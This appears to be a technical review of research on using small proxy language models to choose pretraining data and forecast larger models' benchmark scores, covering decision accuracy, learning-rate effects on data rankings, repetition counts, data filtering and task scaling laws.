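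The signal-to-noise ratio predicted decision accuracy across benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.79, though neither signal nor noise did so alone. For example, CommonsenseQA and MMLU spread the corpora almost equally, with signals of 0.056 and 0.054, but CommonsenseQA has about two and a half times as much noise. With proxies of 150 million parameters, decision accuracy was 69 percent on CommonsenseQA and 89 percent on MMLU.

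The table shows the team's results with those proxies on all ten benchmarks. The last column uses bits per byte instead of accuracy. Bits per byte is a form of the loss, like bits per character, and here it is calculated only on the text of the right answer.

| Benchmark | Decision accuracy, by accuracy | Decision accuracy, by bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| MMLU | 89.0% | 92.0% |
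| ARC Challenge | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.7% | 65.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 65.7% | 82.7% |
| SocialIQA | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| WinoGrande | 49.7% | 75.0% |
| BoolQ | 47.7% | 62.3% |

Using more questions does not necessarily improve decision accuracy. A sample of 1,000 ARC Easy questions gave higher decision accuracy than all of MMLU, which has more than ten times as many. Within MMLU, the 16 subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratio predicted their own target ranking 2.6 points better than the full set did. Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints also helps. When Heineman and colleagues did this for both the small and large models, decision accuracy on the average of 30 benchmarks rose from 68.9 to 71.3 percent with 60-million-parameter proxies.

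Noise does not explain all the wrong predictions. For billion-parameter models on BoolQ, switching to bits per byte raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.5 to 64.8, one of the highest of any benchmark, but decision accuracy reached only 62 percent. The small and large models probably rank the corpora differently on this benchmark.

### Probability moves before accuracy does

The table uses an invented question with two possible answers to show what accuracy doesn't measure. It lists the probability that small and large models assign to each answer after training on corpus A or corpus B.

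| Model | Right answer | Wrong answer | Accuracy | Margin | Right answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, corpus A | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.03 | 0.29 |
| Small, corpus B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.44 |
| Large, corpus A | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0 | −0.03 | 0.40 |
| Large, corpus B | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1 | +0.02 | 0.55 |

Both small models get the question wrong, so accuracy doesn't separate the two corpora. But the small model trained on corpus B gives the right answer twice as much probability as the other does, and the large model trained on B gets the question right. Over hundreds of questions, small differences like this can add up to a clear lead for one corpus while accuracy is still at chance.

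Magnusson and colleagues compared several such continuous measures, while still using accuracy to rank the target models. The two simplest are the probability of the right answer and the total probability of all the answers offered. The share is the first divided by the second. The margin is the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one.

With small proxies, the two simplest measures usually predicted the target ranking at least as well as any other, and they did better on five of the ten benchmarks. The total works even though it rewards a model for giving probability to wrong answers. The team suggests that it shows whether the model was trained on text about the benchmark's subject, since even the wrong answers are usually relevant to that subject. The wrong answers to a physics question, for example, also come from physics.

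The advantage disappeared once the proxy had more than about a tenth of the target's compute. Above that size, accuracy, the margin and the share tended to predict better, and the two simplest measures sometimes got worse as the proxy grew. This makes sense because a large model's accuracy depends on telling right answers from wrong ones, which the probability of the right answer alone does not capture. The choice of measure should therefore depend on how large a proxy the developer can run.

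With continuous measures, proxies using 0.01 percent of the target's compute (about enough to train a model with 10 million parameters) ranked more than 80 percent of pairs correctly on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. They also passed 80 percent on two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, where accuracy had been almost useless because small models can hardly write a working program.

On two mathematics benchmarks, the probability that a small model gave to the correct solution was almost no help in predicting which large model would solve more problems. It did predict, for more than 80 percent of pairs, which large model would give the correct solution more probability. Heineman and colleagues also used the same measure for small and large models, so high decision accuracy in bits per byte does not guarantee that a proxy can predict which large model answers more questions correctly.

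Better measures have since allowed even smaller proxies. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, had a strong language model write step-by-step solutions to the benchmark questions. They then checked how often each token of a solution was among a small model's five most likely next tokens, giving common tokens more weight. This measure ranked more than 85 percent of the DataDecide pairs correctly using models of 4 million parameters, which took about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Ranking by benchmark accuracy needed roughly 10,000 times as much compute. However, the team chose this measure from 80 after seeing how each performed on these same 25 corpora, so it may do less well on new ones.

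### Ten very different kinds of text

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) also found that small models can be informative even when they perform no better than chance. The team trained models on ten sets of text. Six were samples of existing collections, such as books, Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and Markdown files. The other four were selected from C4 by algorithms, and one of them contained the examples expected to harm model performance most. The target models had 760 million parameters and the smallest proxies about 40 million, all trained at a Chinchilla ratio of about 1. For each of six test sets, the team measured whether the training text that gave a small model a lower loss also did so for the large model.

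Proxies with 57 million parameters used 175 times less compute than the target, and their losses generally correlated strongly with the target's. (The paper's appendix gives 82 million parameters and 85 times less compute for the same comparison.) The smallest proxies used 370 times less compute than the target. Their losses still correlated strongly with the target's on four test sets, but much less on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two collections of factual questions.

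On HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of cause and effect, small proxies were no more accurate than random guessing, but their losses correlated strongly with those of the large models. Khaddaj and colleagues also found that, on most individual HellaSwag questions, the training text affected small and large models in much the same way. On SQuAD, the correlation for individual questions was often weak.

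These correlations are consistent with DataDecide's finding that small models pick the wrong corpus in one pair out of five. The ten sets of text differ far more than most of DataDecide's 25 corpora do. A model trained on Markdown files, for example, will probably be bad at everyday English at any size. A few such large gaps can produce a strong correlation even if similar corpora rank differently at different sizes. The study therefore supports using small models to reject clearly unsuitable text, but it is weaker evidence that they can choose between two good web collections.

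The team also used proxies to choose individual training examples. They used models of 125, 350 or 760 million parameters to estimate how much each example in a large pool would help with a particular task, then trained a 760-million-parameter model on the examples with the best estimates. With every proxy size, this model did much better than one trained on a random sample, though the benefit began to shrink when the proxy used about a quarter of the target's compute.

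A similar experiment with image classifiers tested how well such estimates predict the effect of removing training images. On ImageNet, the correlation between predicted and actual losses fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the estimates came from a network 1,000 times smaller than the target. Both correlations are low, so neither network's estimates predicted the losses well.

### One target size and one configuration per size

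DataDecide's target is small by current standards. A proxy with 150 million parameters is about an eighth the size of the target. At the same proportion, a model with 100 billion parameters would need a proxy with about 13 billion. It is unclear whether the 80 percent figure depends on this proportion or on the absolute size of the proxy. The suite also uses only one ratio of tokens to parameters, so it cannot show whether the best corpus changes when finished models train for less or more time.

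Which benchmarks are useful also depends on model size. Heineman and colleagues compared publicly available models and found that SocialIQA's signal-to-noise ratio fell from 8.7 at 1.5 billion parameters to 2.0 at 32 billion. For a set of 500 hard mathematics problems, the ratio rose from 0.9 at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.5 at 7 billion. A developer may therefore need different benchmarks for the proxies and the finished model.

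The team set one configuration for each model size by rules of thumb and used it for all 25 corpora. The learning rate fell from 0.014 in the smallest models to 0.0021 in the largest, and the batch size rose from 32 to 704 sequences. The number of layers did not rise steadily with size. Models with 90 million and 300 million parameters had 16 layers, while those with 150 million had 12. Such irregularities make it harder to fit a smooth curve through the sizes, which may have put the scaling-law methods at a disadvantage.

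Using the same configuration for every corpus keeps the comparison controlled, but the shared learning rate may suit some corpora badly. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* investigates this problem with more than 20,000 training runs.

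## Data rankings that change with the learning rate or the model size

Large AI companies usually divide the work of building a model. A data team compares corpora and recommends one, and a training team then tunes the learning rate, batch size and other settings for it. According to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, the data team should therefore look for the corpus that will win after that tuning:

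$$D^{*} = \arg\min_{D}\ \min_{\lambda}\ \ell_{\text{val}}\big(\theta(D;\lambda)\big)$$

Here $\theta(D;\lambda)$ is the full-size model trained on corpus $D$ with settings $\lambda$, and $\ell_{\text{val}}$ is its loss on held-out text. The inner minimum tunes the settings for each corpus, and the outer minimum picks the corpus. Most published comparisons, including DataDecide, omit the inner minimum and use the same settings for every corpus.

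In runs with a billion-parameter model, the team used six mixtures from RedPajama-V2, a web collection that sorts pages by how well a simple language model trained on Wikipedia predicts them. Mixtures with more of the predictable pages needed higher learning rates. At a rate of 0.003, the mixture with 70 percent predictable pages looked best, but with tuned learning rates its loss was more than 0.05 higher than that of the 50 percent mixture. At rates below 0.001, the ranking was correct.

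A much smaller change in the learning rate reversed the ranking of two versions of DCLM-Baseline. The stricter version left out more pages with repetitive wording. For example, repeated ten-word phrases could make up at most 3 percent of a page's characters, compared with 10 percent in the original. The team trained GPT-2 Small, with 125 million parameters, on both versions at two similar learning rates, with three random seeds each. At the lower rate, the original had the lower loss and the higher average accuracy on five benchmarks. At the slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better. The team suspects that repetitive text suits lower learning rates.

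### One gradient step

A single step of plain gradient descent shows how such a reversal can happen. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the training text, $g_{\text{val}}$ the gradient on the validation text, and $H$ the matrix that describes how the validation loss curves. A step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the validation loss by approximately

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{val}}\cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{T} H g$$

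The first term is large when a step that helps on the training text also helps on the validation text. The second term is the increase in loss from overshooting, which grows with the square of the learning rate, so at very low rates only the first term matters.

The table shows the change in validation loss after one step for two invented corpora, where $a$ is the alignment $g_{\text{val}}\cdot g$ and $b$ is the curvature $g^{T}Hg$.

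| Learning rate | Corpus A ($a$ = 1.0, $b$ = 10) | Corpus B ($a$ = 0.9, $b$ = 6) | Better corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0095 | −0.0087 | A |
| 0.05 | −0.0375 | −0.0375 | tie |
| 0.10 | −0.0500 | −0.0600 | B |

Training on corpus A moves the model in a slightly better direction, but its steps overshoot more. The order flips at a learning rate of $\eta = 2(a_A-a_B)/(b_A-b_B) = 0.05$. The closer two corpora are in alignment, the lower the learning rate must be for alignment alone to decide the order. In real training, the randomness of each batch adds to the second term, but it adds less when batches are larger.

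The expansion explains why the ranking depends on the learning rate, but it gives no reason to expect the ranking at a tiny rate to match the ranking after tuning. In this example, the best rate for each corpus is $a/b$, which lowers the loss by $a^2/2b$, or 0.050 for A and 0.0675 for B. Corpus B is therefore better once both are tuned, although a tiny learning rate favours A. The team relies on experiments and a theorem to argue that the two rankings should match.

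### Proxies that barely learn

The team's remedy is to train the proxies at a learning rate of 0.00001 to 0.000001, instead of the 0.0003 or 0.001 that is standard for these models. Nobody would want to use a model trained this slowly, but the team found that for GPT-2 Small, the loss at a tiny rate correlated strongly with the best loss the same model reached on that corpus after tuning. Small and large models both trained at tiny rates also produced almost identical rankings of the corpora.

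The main test used 23 data recipes. Ten were variations on the Pile, a collection of 22 kinds of text, with some sources removed or reweighted. Three were well-known web corpora, six were the RedPajama mixtures, and four were versions of DCLM-Baseline with stricter repetition filters. The proxies were GPT-2 Small, OPT-125M and Pythia-70M, and the targets were GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and Pythia-1B. All five models trained at a Chinchilla ratio of 1. For each recipe, the team tuned the target over six learning rates, four batch sizes and three weight decay values.

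At standard learning rates, Spearman's rho between the proxy ranking and the tuned ranking of GPT-2 Large was below 0.75. At rates below 0.0001, rho was above 0.92 for all three proxies. These tiny rates also consistently gave the smallest regret, which is how much higher the chosen recipe's loss is than the best recipe's. A developer who trusted the first few choices of a proxy trained at a standard rate could end up with a regret of more than 0.25.

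With low learning rates, rankings also varied less between random seeds and settled early. Pythia-70M ranked the recipes with a rho above 0.95 after 3,000 of its 11,000 steps. At these rates, rho stayed above 0.90 when the team changed the proxy's batch size or weight decay, and above 0.85 when proxies trained for up to eight times as long. The test of longer training used only 14 recipes and a target of 410 million parameters.

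The team also measured the alignment term directly and summed it over the first 2,000 steps. Even at higher learning rates, this sum predicted the tuned target ranking with a rho of about 0.88, while the rho for the proxy's actual loss dropped below 0.4. This is the best evidence that the useful signal comes from alignment and that larger steps obscure it.

It also suggests a weakness, because alignment mostly measures how similar the training text is to the validation text, as the team acknowledges. The main results use validation text from the Pile, and ten of the 23 recipes came from the Pile, so similarity may have predicted the rankings unusually well here. This is less worrying because tiny learning rates also improved the rankings on nearly all the individual kinds of text and benchmarks, but they could still undervalue a corpus whose benefits take longer to appear.

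The way the team tuned the target models may also have favoured the method. Their grid stopped at a learning rate of 0.001, but the best rates in Wen's optimizer study, which used a somewhat different model, were usually several times higher. If some recipes would have done best above 0.001, the supposedly tuned ranking favours recipes that do well at low rates.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem concerns random-feature models, which are networks with two layers of which only the second learns:

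$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta_i\, \sigma(u_i \cdot x)$$

The width is $m$, the first-layer weights $u_i$ keep their random starting values, $\sigma$ is a fixed function, and training adjusts only the $\theta_i$. The theorem assumes that each data source covers all possible inputs and labels them without noise, following a rule that an infinitely wide network could represent. It also assumes that, with enough width and training, learning this rule exactly is the best way to lower the validation loss.

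Suppose the two sources differ in the validation loss they allow at best. The theorem then says that their expected losses come out in the right order if the network is wide enough, the number of steps $T$ is large enough, and

$$\frac{c_0}{T} \le \eta \le \min(\alpha B m,\ \eta_{\max})$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $c_0$, $\alpha$ and $\eta_{\max}$ are constants that depend on the problem.

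The learning rate also has a lower limit. The proof shows that both networks have almost finished learning, so a smaller learning rate requires more steps. The language-model proxies are far from that point. With AdamW, 11,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001 can move a weight by only about 0.011 in total. The theorem describes slow training that has nearly converged, and the expansion describes a single step. The experiments fall between these two cases, so the support for the method is mainly empirical.

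Those results stop at a billion parameters because tuning every target for every recipe takes so much compute. The team always shrank the model and the data together and did not study how small a proxy can be relative to its target. The learning rate can also be too low, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds away a change of less than about 0.0000001 to a weight near 1. The recommended rates did not cause this problem.

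### Repeating scarce text

In all of those runs, the models were trained on each text only once. Developers often have too little of the text they value most, so they train on it several times. A proxy whose weights barely move would probably not show when this repetition starts to do harm. The team leaves repeated text to future work.

In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) trained models on a scarce corpus of 100 million tokens mixed with ordinary web text. The scarce corpus always supplied 80 percent of the training tokens, so a run with $r$ passes over it used 125 million × $r$ tokens in total. Every run had its own complete learning-rate schedule.

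Training for 36 passes instead of 24 on text derived from Wikipedia lowered the loss of a model with 35 million parameters from 3.005 to 2.941, but raised the loss of a model with 80 million parameters from 2.905 to 3.044. The standard deviation between seeds was below 0.01 in all four cases, so noise cannot explain the reversal. A developer who chose the number of passes using the smaller model would have trained the larger one 50 percent longer and got a worse result.

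Two other corpora, medical papers from PubMed and American court decisions, show the trend over a wider range of sizes. The table gives the best of seven repetition counts between 4 and 48.

| Corpus | 35 million | 50 million | 80 million | 200 million | 520 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 48 | 32 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Court decisions | 48 | 32 | 24 | 12 | 12 |

The harm from copying the small model's choice grows quickly with model size. At 520 million parameters, using the number of passes that was best at 80 million raised the loss by 0.854 on PubMed and by 2.492 on the court decisions. On Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematics and code, the loss with 16 passes was 0.007 lower than with 8 at 50 million parameters but about 0.5 higher at 520 million, where 8 passes gave the lower loss in all twelve pairs of runs.

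### Why larger models may tolerate less repetition

An obvious explanation is that a larger model memorises a small corpus sooner, after which further passes teach it little that carries over to new text. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models are more prone to overfitting on small, heavily repeated datasets. Wang and Kanamori are careful not to claim this explanation, though their results fit it.

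One of their controls rules out the length of training as the only cause. They trained 50-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens each, with the same schedule, and varied only the share of Proof-Pile-2. The loss on held-out Proof-Pile-2 text was 0.978 at a share of 80 percent (about 32 passes) and 0.748 at 40 percent (about 16 passes). But the second model also saw three times as much web text, which may have helped. In other runs, the loss on held-out web text kept falling while the loss on the scarce corpus rose, so the models were not getting worse at everything.

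Wang and Kanamori describe the trend with a simple formula:

$$L_N(r) = A_N + \frac{B}{\sqrt{r}} + P\,n\,r$$

Here $n$ is the model size in units of 50 million parameters, $A_N$ is a constant for each size, and $B$ and $P$ are constants for each corpus. The second term is the benefit of longer training, which levels off. The third is the harm, which grows with both the number of passes and the size of the model. Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero gives the best count:

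$$r^{*} = \left(\frac{B}{2Pn}\right)^{2/3}$$

A model 15 times as large should therefore make about a sixth as many passes. On PubMed, the best number of passes measured fell from 48 to 8 when the model grew 15-fold, although 48 was the highest number tested and the true optimum for the smallest model may be higher. When fitted to models of up to 80 million parameters, the formula predicted that a 200-million-parameter model would do best with 9.7 passes on PubMed and 11.4 on the court decisions, and the best measured numbers were 11 and 12. The formula was less accurate on Proof-Pile-2 at 520 million parameters, where it predicted 4 passes but 8 worked better.

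The trend also depends on how the training budget grows. The scarce corpus stayed the same size in these experiments, so at the best repetition count, the smallest model had about 174 training tokens per parameter and the largest had about 2. Wang and Kanamori mention a concurrent study by Li and others that kept tokens per parameter fixed and found that the best repetition count rose slightly with model size.

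### A shortlist instead of a winner

Extrapolating from only the best number of passes at each model size is risky. On Proof-Pile-2, the best measured number was 12 passes at 35 million parameters and 16 at 50 million. A line through those two points gives 24 at 80 million, but the best number turned out to be 8. The numbers of passes tested differed between model sizes, which can make a falling optimum seem to rise.

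Wang and Kanamori's pruning rule uses the whole loss curve at each small model size. They calculate how far each count's loss lies above the lowest loss at that size. For each count, they fit a straight line to this excess loss against the logarithm of model size and extend the line to the target size. They set negative predictions to zero, average the predictions over many resamples of the random seeds, and keep the three counts with the lowest averages. The developer then tests only those three at full size.

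Based on results from models with 35, 50 and 80 million parameters, the rule kept 4, 8 and 12 passes for PubMed at 520 million parameters, and 8, 12 and 16 for the court decisions. Both lists contained the best of the seven counts, as did the lists for 200 million. Keeping the three best counts from the 80-million-parameter models instead would have raised the loss at 520 million by 0.213 for PubMed and 0.658 for the court decisions. The rule needs an estimated 66 percent less compute, including all the small runs, than testing all seven counts at full size.

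At that size, however, the fixed list of 8, 12 and 32 passes also contained both winners, and training with only those three settings would have taken slightly less GPU time than following the rule, including its small runs. At 80 million parameters, the rule's lists beat the fixed one by 0.043 and 0.062. The rule finds the right range of passes, but four successes on two corpora are weak evidence that it is worth the GPU time it takes.

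### Mixtures tuned in short runs

Repeating data can also make a proxy's results misleading when the proxy is as large as the target but trains for less time. Zhou and colleagues mixed WikiText, a set of good Wikipedia articles with 117 million tokens, with FineWeb, a large web corpus, and looked for the mixture that gave the lowest loss on held-out WikiText. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best mixture was 15 percent WikiText when training on 3.74 billion tokens, but 100 percent WikiText in a run a sixteenth as long.

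The short run was right about itself. Training on nothing but WikiText meant only two passes over it in 232 million tokens, but it would mean 32 passes in the full run. The remedy is to shrink the scarce corpus by the same factor as the run. If the full run has $T$ tokens, a share $h$ of them from a corpus of $n$ tokens, a run shortened by a factor $S$ has

$$\frac{(T/S)\,h}{n/S} = \frac{T\,h}{n}$$

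passes, the same as the full one. With a sixteenth of WikiText, the short run came within 10 percentage points of the best mixture.

Without this correction, the team could get similar accuracy by fitting a trend through two run lengths, but this used 19 percent of the full run's tokens instead of 6 percent. With three data sources, a single corrected length was not enough, but two lengths recovered the best mixture for a 757-million-parameter model. The team trained each configuration only once. They also judged the results only on the scarce kinds of text, so a developer who also cares about general web text may need a different mixture.

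The correction failed for the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, raising the error from 25 points to 55. That model did best with about 24 passes over WikiText in the full run, and a sixteenth of WikiText is only 7 million tokens, apparently too few for it to learn from. Models with 757 million parameters or more did best with about 5 passes. Using a proxy that is both smaller and more briefly trained than its target can therefore lead to choosing too much of the scarce text for two reasons, and matching the number of passes corrects only for the shorter training.

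*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that models can reuse a scarce corpus 15 to 20 times when it is mixed with generic text, far more often than when they train on it alone. The best number of repetitions depended on the size of the corpus, the compute budget and the size of the model, so the same limit won't suit both a proxy and its target.

### Filters that help small models only

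A strict quality filter leaves little text to train on. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and compared it with five filtered versions. The mildest filter kept 50 percent of the tokens, RefinedWeb's 13 percent, and DCLM-Baseline's 2.1 percent. They trained models of several sizes until the loss leveled off or the compute ran out, and scored each model by its average loss on three cleaner collections of text.

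Models with 15 million parameters performed worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on four of the five filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens. In models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five, and it overtook them earlier in training when the model was larger.

Repetition probably explains part of this. A run of 10 billion tokens makes about 15 passes over the unfiltered sample, 115 over the RefinedWeb version and more than 700 over the DCLM version. But the larger models also benefited from text with its words in random order, which still preserves information about which words occur together. When Mohri and colleagues added such pages, the 15-million-parameter model got worse, but the 330-million-parameter model improved after about 11 billion training tokens, even when the scrambled pages outnumbered the intact ones.

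They attribute this to model capacity. A large model can learn the patterns of good and bad text separately, while in a small one they compete for the same parameters. They prove a version of this for a linear model learning several unrelated tasks. If its rank, the number of independent patterns it can store, is at least the number of tasks, it learns them all and the junk does no harm. If the rank is too low, the model keeps the patterns that reduce its total error most, and some of those may be junk.

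Filtering still seems better at today's scale. For a model with a billion parameters, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. From such crossings, Mohri and colleagues estimate that a developer with all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would need about $10^{30}$ operations before training without the filter gave better results. They put the largest training runs at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, a two-thousandth as many. The estimate extrapolates from samples of up to 10 billion tokens to a collection 24,000 times as large, so it could be very inaccurate.

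## Predicting task scores that small models cannot yet reach

Developers care less about loss than about what a finished model can do, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a working program. Small models fail hard tasks like these nearly every time or do no better than guessing, so their accuracy cannot be used to rank recipes. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, measured accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, as models of several sizes trained on more of the same text. Accuracy rose steadily in the larger models but was noisy and tended to fall in a model with a billion parameters, so a developer relying on that model might have concluded that extra training does harm.

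Some teams avoid the problem by using proxies with up to 15 billion parameters, but this is expensive. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens can cost more than $50,000 per run.

### From compute to loss to accuracy

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) predict accuracy in two steps. They first use Hoffmann's formula to predict the task loss from the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$. The task loss is the bits per byte on the text of the right answers. They then convert this loss into accuracy with the S-shaped curve that Magnusson's team also used. They fit both formulas separately for each benchmark.

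The data come from a "ladder" of 16 small models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four Chinchilla ratios from 1 to 10. Because the ratio varies, the fit can separate the effect of parameters from that of tokens, which was hardly possible with the DataDecide models. One target model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion. Training the ladder took less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the two targets.

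The table gives the errors as percentages of the true value. The first two columns show the error of each step when tested separately on the 7-billion-parameter model, with the second step starting from the model's true task loss.

| Benchmark | Step 1: loss | Step 2: accuracy | Both steps, 7 billion | Both steps, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
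| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| SocialIQA | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| ARC Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| ARC Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% | 17.5% |

On the first four benchmarks, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points of the true accuracy. Across all eight, they were off by about 4 points on average, while single-step forecasts from $N$ and $D$ were off by more than 30. Luck contributed to some of the good results. On SocialIQA, each step was wrong by more than 4 percent, but the two errors partly cancelled.

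An average error of 4 points is useful for planning, but it is too large for choosing between recipes as similar as DataDecide's corpora.

Using the loss on C4 web text in place of the task loss cut the error on ARC Challenge from 16.9 to 1.4 percent for the smaller target, but raised it on HellaSwag from 1.4 to 4.5 percent. A developer would need to know beforehand which loss to use. Bhagia and colleagues suggest checking how much a benchmark's results vary over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model. Across ten benchmarks, the variation in task loss correlated at 0.82 with the error of the second step. Without WinoGrande, which had the noisiest loss and by far the largest error, the correlation is only about 0.33.

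The method also needs small models that already do better than chance. Like Magnusson's team, Bhagia and colleagues scored answers by their probability, because the ability to choose the right letter from a list appears only at several billion parameters. An invented benchmark with four answers per question shows what goes wrong otherwise:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(L) = 0.25 + \frac{0.75}{1+e^{12(L-L_0)}}$$

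Suppose a curve relates a model's accuracy to its task loss, and $L_0$ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between chance and perfect. At a loss of 1.0, accuracy is 25.6 percent if $L_0$ is 0.6 and 25.1 percent if $L_0$ is 0.4. With 1,000 questions, luck alone shifts a score by more than a point, so scores from small models with losses of 1.0 or higher can't be used to tell the two curves apart. At a loss of 0.5, however, accuracy is 83 percent if $L_0$ is 0.6 and 42 percent if it is 0.4. Even a perfect prediction of the target model's loss could therefore leave its accuracy unknown.

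### Tasks that do not scale smoothly

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked whether performance on 46 tasks from an earlier study followed a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss. It did on only 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to extrapolate.

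The earlier study, *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre et al., 2025), reached a more optimistic conclusion because it predicted something easier. Using a twentieth of the compute, it predicted two larger models' error rates averaged over a group of tasks. An average can be predictable even when many of the individual task scores are not, because their irregularities partly cancel.

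Emergent scaling is one of three irregular patterns that are especially hard to predict with proxies. Performance stays near chance as models grow and then rises quickly, as it does when models must answer multiple-choice questions with a letter.

In inverse scaling, larger models do worse. McKenzie and others collected examples in 2023, including a task in which the model has to finish a famous saying with an unusual word. Larger models have memorized the saying better, so they are more likely to finish it the usual way.

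In U-shaped scaling, performance falls and then recovers as models grow. One task describes a bet and asks whether taking it was the right decision. In the worked examples, every good bet wins and every bad one loses, so a model can wrongly infer that only the outcome matters. Accuracy on this task fell as models grew, until OpenAI's GPT-4 got nearly every question right. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

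The pattern can depend on how researchers set up the test, so the 39 percent is not a fixed share of all tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre's results with those of DataDecide models. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA changed direction with scale in Gadre's models but followed a clean trend in the DataDecide models, and the two teams had used different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in the DataDecide models, apparently because their losses covered too narrow a range. Lourie, Hu and Cho left out SocialIQA because the software that Gadre's team used had marked wrong answers as correct.

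The choice of held-out text matters too. On CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation, RedPajama looked like better training data than C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer and others argued in 2023 that many sudden jumps in task scores come from the way researchers score answers. For example, a solution might have 50 steps, with the model equally likely to get each one right, and the answer might count only if every step is right.

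| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all 50 right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 60.5% |

The model improves gradually, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up. A measure that gives credit for each step would show the improvement much earlier. This is why continuous measures made DataDecide's programming benchmarks usable with small proxies. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that bits per byte generally gave smoother trends than accuracy in models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

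Better measures do not remove every jump. Du and others reported in 2024 that some abilities appeared only once a model's pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even on continuous measures. Lourie and colleagues likewise conclude in their paper on small-scale experiments that choosing the measure carefully reduces the irregularity but does not eliminate it. A smooth measure can also improve while the model remains unable to work out the answers, since the model may give more probability to the text of the right answer because it has learned the style of the answers.

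### Reading a strong model's reasoning

Koh and colleagues designed a measure called rBridge for tasks that are still too hard for small models. They have a strong model solve each benchmark question and save its reasoning. They then compute the probability that the small model assigns to each token of that reasoning, given the tokens before it, so the small model doesn't have to solve the question itself.

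The choice of text matters because small models predict text poorly when it is unlike their training data. Benchmark answers are often terse, and the small model's loss on them can be as noisy as its accuracy. Across five benchmarks, replacing the official answer with the strong model's reasoning lowered a billion-parameter model's loss by 75 percent on average. Koh and colleagues also leave out stock phrases such as "Final Answer:", which are rare in ordinary text.

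Next, rBridge weights the loss on each token $t_i$:

$$\text{weighted loss}(t_i) = -\log p_{\text{small}}(t_i) \times w_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the strong model's confidence in the token, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The two models may split words into different tokens, so the program assigns the strong model's probabilities to individual letters and averages them over each of the small model's tokens. Suppose the small model gives both a key step of the calculation and a decorative word a probability of 0.05, so each has a loss of 3.0. With weights of 0.9 and 0.2, the step adds 2.7 to the total and the word only 0.6. The team assumes that the tokens the strong model is most confident in matter most for solving the problem.

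To test the measure, the team used models with 1, 13 and 32 billion parameters trained on the same text. They compared the models every 250 billion training tokens, up to 3.75 trillion, and fitted a curve to predict the large model's accuracy from the small model's score. The six benchmarks covered mathematics, science, common sense and programming. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the large model's accuracy that the curve explains, and the error is the curve's error on held-out checkpoints, in percentage points.

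| Measure on the small model | $R^2$, 13 billion | Error, 13 billion | $R^2$, 32 billion | Error, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 3.7 | 0.31 | 19.8 |
| Number of wrong tokens | 0.38 | 3.4 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| Loss on the official answer | 0.49 | 5.2 | 0.49 | 3.3 |
| Loss on the reasoning, unweighted | 0.87 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 1.5 |
| rBridge | 0.87 | 1.4 | 0.83 | 1.5 |

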